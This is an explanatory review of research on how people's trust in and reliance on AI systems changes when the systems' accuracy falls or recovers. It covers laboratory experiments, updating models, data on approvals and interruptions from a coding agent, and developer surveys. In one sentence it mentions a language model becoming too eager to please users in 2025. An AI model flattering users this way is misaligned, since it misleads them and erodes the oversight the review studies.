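A system's accuracy figure usually dates from before deployment, so it stays the same when performance falls. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments to test whether such a figure still matters once laypeople have seen a model at work. They asked participants how much they trusted the model and counted how often participants changed their predictions to match it. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected trust, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. An outdated validation result can therefore keep influencing users, especially those who see little of the system's real performance.

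Explaining a system's stated accuracy more clearly may not improve how people use the system. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily lead them to rely on it more sensibly or make better decisions with it.

People need feedback to observe a system's accuracy, and many users get little of it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that it can take a long time to learn whether a long-term investment or a college admission was a good decision. If a college rejects an applicant on a model's advice, it will never see how that person would have done. The college would eventually notice from students' grades if the model started to recommend weak applicants,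 but the model could reject strong ones for years without anyone noticing.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Lu and Yin suspected that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure of their own answer. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each case, they read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and gave a final answer. Nobody told them whether they or the model had been right.

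In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly given the same answer to each. This popular answer was right in 14 cases. Lu and Yin made three versions of the model, each with 14 right answers. The versions agreed with the popular answer in eight, 14 and all 20 cases.

In the last ten cases, where people tend to feel unsure, all three versions gave the same advice. Participants whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to switch to its answer when their first answer differed. The gap between the high-agreement and low-agreement groups was about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group also thought the model was more accurate, although its accuracy was the same, and tended to follow it more whether its advice was right or wrong.

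The design of the first 20 cases shows how costly this habit can be.

| Out of 20 cases | Low-agreement model | High-agreement model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 14 | 14 |
| Model is right and the popular answer is wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Model is wrong and the popular answer is right | 6 | 0 |

The high-agreement model gave the same answers as most people, including in the six cases they got wrong, so it could not correct a typical participant. The low-agreement model was right in all six. It would have been more useful to anyone who could tell when to follow it, but participants relied on it least.

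In a second experiment, 466 participants also learned, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then depended mostly on this figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them. Lu and Yin also see a risk in this, because people who look only at overall accuracy may ignore useful clues in the cases where they and the model disagree.

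Both experiments compared people who used different models. The results show which clues people use, but not how quickly someone would react if a familiar model got worse.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Judging a model by agreement works reasonably well if the person and the model make their mistakes independently. Suppose a doctor is right with probability $h$ on yes-or-no questions and a model with probability $m$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

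$$P(\text{agree}) = hm + (1-h)(1-m).$$

If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, they agree on 74% of cases. If the model's accuracy then falls to 70%, they agree on 62%. Accuracy has dropped by 20 percentage points, but agreement has dropped by only 12. For a doctor who is right 60% of the time, agreement falls from 58% to 54%, which hardly anyone would notice. The people who most need good advice are therefore the least able to tell from agreement that it has become worse.

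If a doctor and a model make the same mistakes, they can agree more often as the model gets worse. Suppose the first doctor is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. After a shift, the model is wrong on 30 cases, including the doctor's 20. The two now disagree on only ten cases, so their agreement has risen from 74% to 90%, even though the model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%. A doctor who judged the model by agreement would trust it more than before.

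If a hospital retrained a model on its doctors' past diagnoses, the model would learn their mistakes along with their skill, so it could agree with them more often without being right more often. The same may happen when a language model becomes too eager to please, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

Users also cannot assume that agreement with an AI means the same thing on every kind of case. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI predictions on some topics, then tested it on a topic left out of the fitting. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the formula transferred better to some topics than to others, and these differences sometimes coincided with large changes in how human and AI predictions were related. Some topics showed no loss, and on one group of questions about prices the formula did better than one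 fitted on that topic.

### Relying more on unfamiliar cases

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied covariate shift by comparing how people relied on a model for cases that resembled its training data and for cases that did not. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), participants relied on the model more for the unfamiliar cases, although it performed worse on them. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, attribute this to participants' belief that they themselves also performed worse on these cases.

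The choice can be sensible from the user's point of view and still be wrong. Suppose a new kind of case lowers a person's accuracy from 80% to 60% and the model's from 90% to 50%. The person can feel that the cases have become harder for them, but not that the model has become less accurate. If they still believe the model is right 90% of the time, its advantage seems to have grown from 10 percentage points to 30, even though they would now do better without it.

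Other studies that Zhang and colleagues review fit this explanation. People tend to rely on AI more when a decision feels hard. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people also judge a model to be less accurate when it gets easy cases wrong than when it gets difficult ones wrong. People will probably soon notice a shift that causes mistakes any user would recognise, such as a photo program labelling a dog as a bicycle, but they may not notice one that causes mistakes on borderline tumours.

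People and AI can still work well together when the AI performs worse on unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that experiments should include such cases because a weaker AI system leaves more room for a person to improve on it. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Liu, Lai and Tan's results on predicting reoffending and people's professions suggested that a human-AI team is more likely to beat either one alone on unfamiliar cases. This is compatible with Chiang and Yin's findings, since people can rely too much on a weak model and still improve on its results.

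### A sudden collapse in chess advice

In an experiment published in 2022, Chong, Zhang and colleagues had participants choose a chess move, see an AI system's suggestion and then make their final choice, 30 times in all. In one group, 80% of the suggestions were good for the first 20 trials and only 20% for the last ten. Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* to measure how much of their performance people kept.

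| Trials | Good suggestions | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 70% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 21% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 33% |

Right after the change, participants did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. They may not have accepted them all, since a weak player who ignored the AI could also score 21%. But the moves they chose before seeing the advice didn't get comparably worse, so harder positions or tiredness can't explain the drop in their results. In the last five trials, their results improved by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19), which suggests that some of them had begun to reject bad suggestions.

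Liu also checked how many participants regained at least 90% of their own earlier performance in the last five trials. Of the 48 who had made good moves often enough at the start for a meaningful comparison, only four (8.3%) did.

The 8.3% measures how few people could make up for the lost help, and many more may have noticed that something was wrong. Players' earlier performance included the benefit of good advice. Suppose a player finds a good move 40% of the time alone and 70% with the AI's help. If this player realises on trial 22 that the AI has become useless and ignores it from then on, they will fall back to about 40% and count as not having recovered. With only five trials to judge by, a player who earlier scored 70% would also need four good moves out of five to count as recovered.

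The change was far more severe than ordinary drift. Bad suggestions rose from two in ten to eight in ten between one trial and the next, whereas the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed lost a modest part of their ranking ability over many months. The 2023 change in GPT-4's formatting is a closer match. After that change, far fewer of its replies ran directly as programs, and developers would almost certainly have noticed because their code stopped running.

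### A stepwise decline in image advice

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), from Paderborn University, describes four experiments with a slower decline. Sixty-one students took part in a laboratory and 70 people online. Some learned to sort coloured shapes into two types, while others judged whether pictures were real or made by AI. They first did the task alone, then repeated it in a second session with advice from what they believed was an AI system. In the laboratory, the second session took place at least a day after the first. The researchers told participants that a validation test had shown the system to be very good. In fact, the researchers had made up the advice themselves, so they could set its accuracy.

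| Block of 24 images | Average accuracy of advice | Questions about trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 90% | after block 2 |
| 4 | 75% | after block 4 |
| 5 | 60% | none |
| 6 | 45% | after block 6 |
| 7 to 9 | 90% | after blocks 8 and 9 |

Participants did worse while the advice was poor and recovered as soon as it improved. Their d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing, fell from 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 and then returned to 2.0. For a person who favours neither answer, that is a fall from about 84% correct to about 75%. The advice in the three bad blocks was right only 60% of the time on average, so participants did not accept all of it.

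Reported trust followed a different course. It showed no clear change after the block at 75%, was lower after the blocks at 60% and 45%, and did not clearly recover during the three good blocks that followed. Distrust showed the reverse pattern. Yet participants said they were using the advice as much as at the start, and their performance supports this. Someone who asked them only about trust would have concluded that the bad phase had put them off the system, when it had barely changed how they used it afterwards.

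The study's results, discussion and conclusion all report that trust fell and distrust rose after the decline. The abstract states the opposite, which appears to be a mistake.

The researchers also tested whether a warning would help. They advised half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and told them that AI mistakes can be obvious to humans and that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones. They told the others only that the AI was generally very good but could make errors.

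The warning did not improve performance. Compared with working alone, the warned group gained 0.85 in d′ and the unwarned group 0.89. Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally, while correct advice helped the warned group slightly less. Results differed between the four experiments, and only the laboratory version of the shapes task showed a benefit. *Interacting with fallible AI* compares the warning to the notices in chatbots that tell users to check the answers. Such a general warning gives users a reason to doubt every answer but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong.

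### How large a decline can a user see?

The design of the Paderborn experiments does not support the precise conclusion that people overlook a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% but notice a fall to 60%. When participants answered the second trust question, they had seen only one block at 75%, with an average of six wrong answers instead of the earlier two or three. Chance variation makes such a difference hard to spot. Even someone who knew the right answer to every image and treated five or more errors in a block as a warning sign would have missed the fall about one time in four, and would have raised a false alarm in about one in twelve blocks at 90%.

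The next trust question came only after both of the worse blocks, so *Interacting with fallible AI* does not show whether trust fell because errors became more frequent or because they had gone on for longer.

A short calculation shows how much the size of a decline matters for noticing it. The calculation assumes that a user learns the truth about every case, keeps count, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a decline with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

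| Fall in accuracy | Cases the user needs to see |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 20% | about 4 |
| From 90% to 75% | about 40 |
| From 90% to 87% | about 700 |

A chess player can therefore notice the collapse within a few moves. A doctor who sees ten predictions a week would need about a month to notice the fall to 75% and more than a year to notice the fall to 87%, which is closer to the slow losses in Kopanitsa's hospitals. In practice doctors would take longer, because they do not normally keep such a count and often learn the outcome late or never.

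The order of errors probably matters too. The Paderborn researchers cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that errors in a row damage trust more than the same number of errors spread out. Users may therefore be more likely to notice a failed data connection that spoils every prediction for an afternoon than an ageing model that makes the same number of extra mistakes over a year.

### From short experiments to daily work

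The participants in most of these experiments were students or online workers who made between 30 and a few hundred decisions for small rewards. A decline was in some ways easier for them to notice than it would be at work, because they had one task and no interruptions, and in the experiments where advice got worse, the drop was larger than in most deployed systems. But they also had no professional knowledge to check the advice against, and the Paderborn participants had just heard that the AI was very good, which made a decline harder to notice.

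A study by Küper and colleagues, included in Liu's reanalysis, gives some idea of how professionals differ from non-experts. Its 223 participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. They judged 24 cases, and the AI's advice was wrong in five. On those five, their share of correct answers fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 44% afterwards. In a similar study of non-experts who judged art, the share fell from 51% to 34%.

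The dermatology participants changed their answers less often than those in the art study, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% in the art study. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31%. They were therefore not necessarily better at spotting bad advice. Such caution limits the damage when a system gets worse, even if nobody notices the decline, but users also lose much of the benefit while the system is good. The two studies used different tasks, so experience may not be the only reason for the difference.

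The invented advice in the Paderborn experiments also lacked a clue that real users might have, because its errors were random and followed no pattern that participants could learn. Real shifts often affect particular cases, such as patients from a new clinic or images from a new scanner. People can learn such patterns, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did. A radiologist might likewise learn that a system has become unreliable on images from one machine, but only with feedback and enough of those images.

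People at work can also compare notes. Thousands of users together see enough cases to recognise a small decline that one user might miss. Users' complaints helped to reveal the 2025 faults in Claude, although contradictions between them made the causes harder to find.

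## How does trust change after failures and improvements?

Some users cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions when the tool got worse in 2026. Whether a repair restores such users' trust depends on how people learn from good and bad results. A common view in research on automation is that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Many experiments support one part of this view, that a single failure lowers trust more than a single success raises it. The evidence is mixed on the other part, that trust takes longer to recover after a bad period than it took to fall.

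### One failure against one success

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured trust after every decision. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they gave a first answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right, which also told them whether the aid had been right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

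| Aid's advice | Participant's first answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Wrong advice lowered participants' trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led participants to give up a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer. Right advice raised trust more when it corrected a mistake than when it confirmed what the participant already thought. If doctors react in the same way, those who catch an AI system's error will lose less trust in the system than those who act on the same error.

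Earlier studies with far fewer failures found the same imbalance. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked through five batteries with a robot. Trust in a reliable robot rose overall, but only the first increase was statistically significant, while most of the decreases in trust in an unreliable robot were significant. However, trust in the reliable robot was already fairly high after the first battery, so it had less room to rise.

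In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable during different parts of the run. These drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. Overall, their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This fits the results on pictures, where people judged the aid partly by how the joint task turned out.

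### A fair judge also reacts more to failures

Failures affect trust more than successes do, and much of this difference may arise because the systems are usually right rather than because users are biased. Suppose a user has seen an aid give eight right answers and two wrong ones, and so estimates its accuracy at 80%. Another right answer would raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, to 82% (nine out of 11), while another wrong answer would lower it by 7, to 73% (eight out of 11), even though the user gives every case the same weight.

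Trust can stay level only if users react strongly to failures. A system that is right 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, so trust in it will drift up or down unless each failure lowers trust four times as much as each success raises it.

A ratio of three is not clearly excessive by this standard. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 points for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. A person who simply counted successes and failures, and whose estimate of an aid's accuracy was 75%, would also react three times as strongly to a failure as to a success. This comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. Still, a sharp drop in trust after an error doesn't by itself show that people are judging the machine unfairly.

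### When a system improves

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested whether trust rises when a system becomes more reliable as well as falling when it becomes less so. Participants saw images made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and said which colour was more common, with advice from an automated aid. They did this 300 times, in six blocks of 50, and rated their trust every ten trials. They were not told whether they or the aid had been right. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other.

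Trust began high in the group whose aid got worse, stayed high for a while and then fell. It also fell in the group whose aid improved, even though the aid made no mistakes in the last block. Yet this group's answers became more accurate as the aid improved, which suggests that participants were still using at least some of its advice.

A second experiment started the aid at 70% and raised it to 100% by the fourth block, where it stayed. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

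The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, suggests that people who begin with a poor aid learn to disregard it and stop checking it, so they never find out that it has improved. The data only partly fit this explanation. In the first block, people whose aid was right 70% of the time trusted it less than people whose aid was right 50% of the time. If early errors had reduced trust, the 50% group should have trusted its aid less. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

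Participants' growing confidence in themselves could be another part of the explanation, but not all of it, because self-confidence and trust both rose in the second experiment. In both experiments, trust also followed the aid's reliability more closely when people's self-confidence was higher. Growing self-confidence could lower trust if participants judged the aid by how often it agreed with them, as people without feedback did in Lu and Yin's experiments. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would then think a perfect aid was wrong on 30% of trials.

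Two follow-up experiments used the same colour task and six reliability levels, and each analysis included 80 participants. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked participants to answer before and after the advice, to count how often they switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their own. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told participants the correct answer after every trial.

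| | Feedback | Trust when the aid got worse | Trust when the aid improved | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | None | Fell | Fell | Accuracy of answers followed the aid's reliability |
| Holland and colleagues | None | No clear change | No clear change | Switching and accuracy followed the aid's reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Every trial | Steady, at a higher level | Steady, at a lower level | Accuracy of answers followed the aid's reliability |

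Trust in an improving system did not fall again in either follow-up, so the original fall is a weak basis for general advice, such as Rittenberg and colleagues' suggestion that automation should be about 70% reliable before people start using it. A lack of feedback can't fully explain why trust didn't rise, because the same thing happened when participants learned the answer every time.

In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people who began with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than chance. But Holland and colleagues found no such difference between their groups. The most consistent result across the three experiments is that people's use of the aid followed its reliability more closely than their stated trust did. The change in behaviour was small, though. With each block, people whose aid improved switched to its answer about 2 percentage points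 more often, and those in the other group about 3 points less often. The difference between these trends was clear, although neither trend was clear on its own.

### Five confident mistakes

Many AI systems state how confident they are, so they can mislead users about their reliability as well as give wrong answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so participants couldn't look up the answers.

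Normally the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45 to 85% for right answers and from 20 to 55% for wrong ones. But for one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence of 70 to 100%. The system then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group went on to bet about 5 cents per question, compared with about 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers.

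Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of misleading answers.

| Misleading answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

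A single misleading answer had no clear effect on bets, and seeing more than five did not lower bets further than seeing five. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five misleading answers could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people who had seen none, but they were still less willing to act on that judgement and bet 1.5 cents less. In the Paderborn experiments, participants likewise used the repaired advice as well as before, but their reported trust stayed low.

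The lower bets cost participants money, because they won far more often than they lost. Some caution was reasonable, however, because unlike the comparison group, they had seen the system's confidence mislead them five times and had reason to expect that it could happen again. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it shows that distrust can outlast 45 questions but does not show whether it lasts for weeks.

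Underconfident answers also reduced people's earnings. Another group saw the AI give five right answers with a stated confidence of only 10 to 40%. Their bets fell less than those of people who had seen confident mistakes, but they later earned only slightly more, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 cents. People who had seen only normal answers earned 5.2 cents.

### How far distrust spreads

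A language model may be good at one kind of task and poor at another, so it matters whether users judge it separately on each. In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics and trivia questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. The second drop was more than half the size of the first, even though the system had never misled participants on those questions and every question was labeled by type.

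*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that expectations also carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 participants did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned whether it was right, and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

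A participant whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference to this starting estimate once the researchers accounted for the participant's final estimate from that task. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Among participants with the same estimate, those who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often.

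Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting trust between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A system's performance on one task is usually some evidence about its performance on another, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. The risk is carrying over too much trust. Someone impressed by the system's answers about pictures, which were right 90% of the time, would be wrong to expect similar accuracy on grammar.

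### Small changes or none at all

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared people's estimates with a version of the counting rule:

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Here $p_0$ is the person's first estimate, S is the number of past cases to which they give the same weight as that estimate, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. With $p_0 = 0.8$ and S = 10, one wrong answer lowers the estimate to 73%, as in the earlier example. On average, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would be a drop to about 76%.

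An average of one half could mean that everyone reacts weakly, or that people often don't react at all but react fully when they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found something closer to the second pattern. In 67.3% of trials, participants' estimates did not change. When estimates did change, they followed the counting rule at 95% of the expected rate. The 95% figure excludes every trial without a change, so it doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners.

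A person's belief can change even if their reported estimate doesn't. Someone whose belief slips from 80% to 78% may not bother to move the slider, or may round to the nearest ten, and such small changes are indistinguishable from real inertia in the data. In the colour experiments, too, trust ratings may have stayed steady while use of the aid changed because people adjusted their behaviour without moving the slider.

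Participants who never changed an estimate were off by an average of 30 percentage points at the end of a task, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although both groups started about equally far off.

The reanalysis also tests more fairly whether failures carry extra weight, because it accounts for how far each result was from what the person expected. Participants were more likely to change their estimate after a surprising result. When results were equally surprising, they were slightly more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. This suggests that failures do carry slightly more weight, but *The Belief Update Gate* notes that the difference could also arise because high estimates have little room to rise, or because people use the slider coarsely.

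### An illustrative updating rule

A simple rule shows what an asymmetry between successes and failures would and would not imply. It is an illustration, and nobody fitted it to data. Let trust T be a number between 0 and 1. After a success, it moves 5% of the way towards 1, and after a failure, 10% of the way towards 0:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} T + 0.05\,(1-T) & \text{after a success} \\ T - 0.10\,T & \text{after a failure} \end{cases}$$

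If the system is right with probability p, expected trust settles where the average gain equals the average loss:

$$0.05\,p\,(1-T) = 0.10\,(1-p)\,T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

This gives about 0.82 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 0.43 for one that is right 60% of the time. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, stays there until trust has settled, and then returns to 90%.

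| Trials since the change | Expected trust after the drop | Expected trust after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Trust completes half of its adjustment about 10 trials after the drop and about 12 after the recovery. It therefore recovers from a bad period almost as fast as it fell, even though each failure has twice the weight of a success. When trust is at 0.82, it takes eight successes in a row to make up for a single failure.

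In this rule, the asymmetry has a more lasting effect on the level where trust settles. If T is the accuracy a user expects, the user will underestimate the 90% system's accuracy by 8 percentage points and the 60% system's by 17, however long they use either system. With equal steps of 5%, expected trust would settle at exactly 0.90 and 0.60.

The rule cannot reproduce several of the experimental findings. It predicts that trust will rise as an aid improves from 50% to 100%, but Rittenberg and colleagues saw it fall. Under the rule, less than 3% of an initial difference in trust would remain after 50 trials at 60% accuracy, yet trust differed between Holland and Neyedli's two groups for 300 trials. In the betting game, the rule would leave trust at most 8% below normal after question 40, while actual bets were 22% lower. The rule also treats confident and hesitant mistakes alike and does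 not separate trust in mathematics from trust in trivia. It changes trust after every trial, although most reported estimates do not change that often.

Learning rules that update at more than one speed match people's estimates of reliability better. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight models of learning on data from 240 students who classified ships with automated advice. In most groups, the reliability of the advice changed without warning. After each case, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The model that fitted best in seven of eight groups keeps two running estimates. The slow one typically moves 1 to 4% of the way towards each new result, and the fast one 11 to 44%. The model normally uses the slow estimate but switches to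 the fast one when the two are far apart. Both estimates give successes and failures equal weight, so the model can produce sharp drops in estimated reliability after errors without a built-in bias against the machine.

No single model described everyone. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model in which people do not learn at all fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. Strickland and colleagues found this especially often in the group whose advice fell only from 90% to 70% accuracy before recovering.

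## How does reliance change over months of real use?

Laboratory experiments on trust are usually short. Someone who uses a system at work for a year sees far more of its successes and failures, builds habits around it and does less of the task unaided. Over that time they may accept more or less of the output, check it differently (for example, by reviewing the finished result instead of approving each step), and lose some of the skill they need to notice errors. A driver who has used lane-keeping assistance for six months might switch it on for more of each trip, watch the road instead of steering, and become slower at correcting the car by hand. Researchers who measured reliance only by how often the assistance was on would miss the change in checking and the loss of skill.

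A rise in acceptance is hard to interpret without a measure of how well the system performed. If the system has improved, or if users have learned where it is reliable, accepting more of its output is sensible. If it has stayed the same or got worse, the rise may be complacency, meaning people check less than the risk of error calls for.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking and can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also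 interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when Claude starts until it stops), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Users can switch off approvals more often and also interrupt the agent more often, because interrupting replaces approving as a way to catch mistakes. A user who approves every action can reject a wrong step before it happens, so there is nothing to interrupt. A user who has switched approvals off sees the mistake only when the agent is already at work, and has to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

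The interruption rate is weaker evidence of attention than it seems, because a turn can contain few or many actions. Suppose new users' turns averaged five actions and experienced users' turns averaged 15. Rates of 5% and 9% per turn would then mean 1 interruption per 100 actions for new users and 0.6 for experienced ones. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone.

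Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the tool. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic measured the agent's success only among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This group seems to have had good reason to give the agent more freedom, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the same is true of its customers. The customers' longest turns nearly doubled between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic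 suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

People also supervised complex tasks less closely than simple ones. When other companies' agents acted through Anthropic's API, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, although customers may review the finished work in ways that Anthropic can't see. A later Anthropic report puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so these habits now affect a large part of many users' work.

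### More use, less confidence in checking

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Say they can solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
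| Say they can check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |

Hümmer and colleagues argue that AI has moved the bottleneck in problem-solving from finding an answer to verifying it. Their data fit this idea but are too limited to establish it. Some participants dropped out between waves and new ones joined, so the percentages may differ because different people answered. The fall from 86% to 68% amounts to about 18 of 21 people in the first wave and 15 of 22 in the last, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants also rated their own ability to check answers, but nobody tested that ability. Lower ratings might mean that people had lost skill, or that experience had taught them how hard AI answers are to verify.

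In each wave, participants also attempted four mathematics problems, ranging from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under several constraints. In the last wave, 93.8% of those who rated their solution to the hardest problem thought it was correct, but only 47.8% of submitted answers were correct. The two figures may cover different groups of people, because the researchers asked only those who had used ChatGPT to rate their confidence, and about half of the participants said they would use it for that problem. The researchers marked participants' answers but did not record how often ChatGPT was right, so the study can't show whether heavier use was justified.

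### Developers use AI more and trust it less

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But the share who trust the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports. Jeffrey's *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less* gives lower figures from the same survey, 40% and 29%, but a similar drop. Active distrust grew from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

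People can sensibly use a tool they don't trust if its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a function by hand. Generating it with an AI tool and testing it takes 10 minutes, and if it fails, the developer writes it by hand. If the tool is right 60% of the time, the average is 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 minutes, and the tool saves time as long as it is right more than one time in three. If generating and testing the function took 25 minutes, the average would be 37 minutes, which is slower than writing it by hand. Falling trust combined with rising use may therefore mean that developers have learned to expect errors and test for them. It could also mean that they feel pressure to use tools they would rather avoid.

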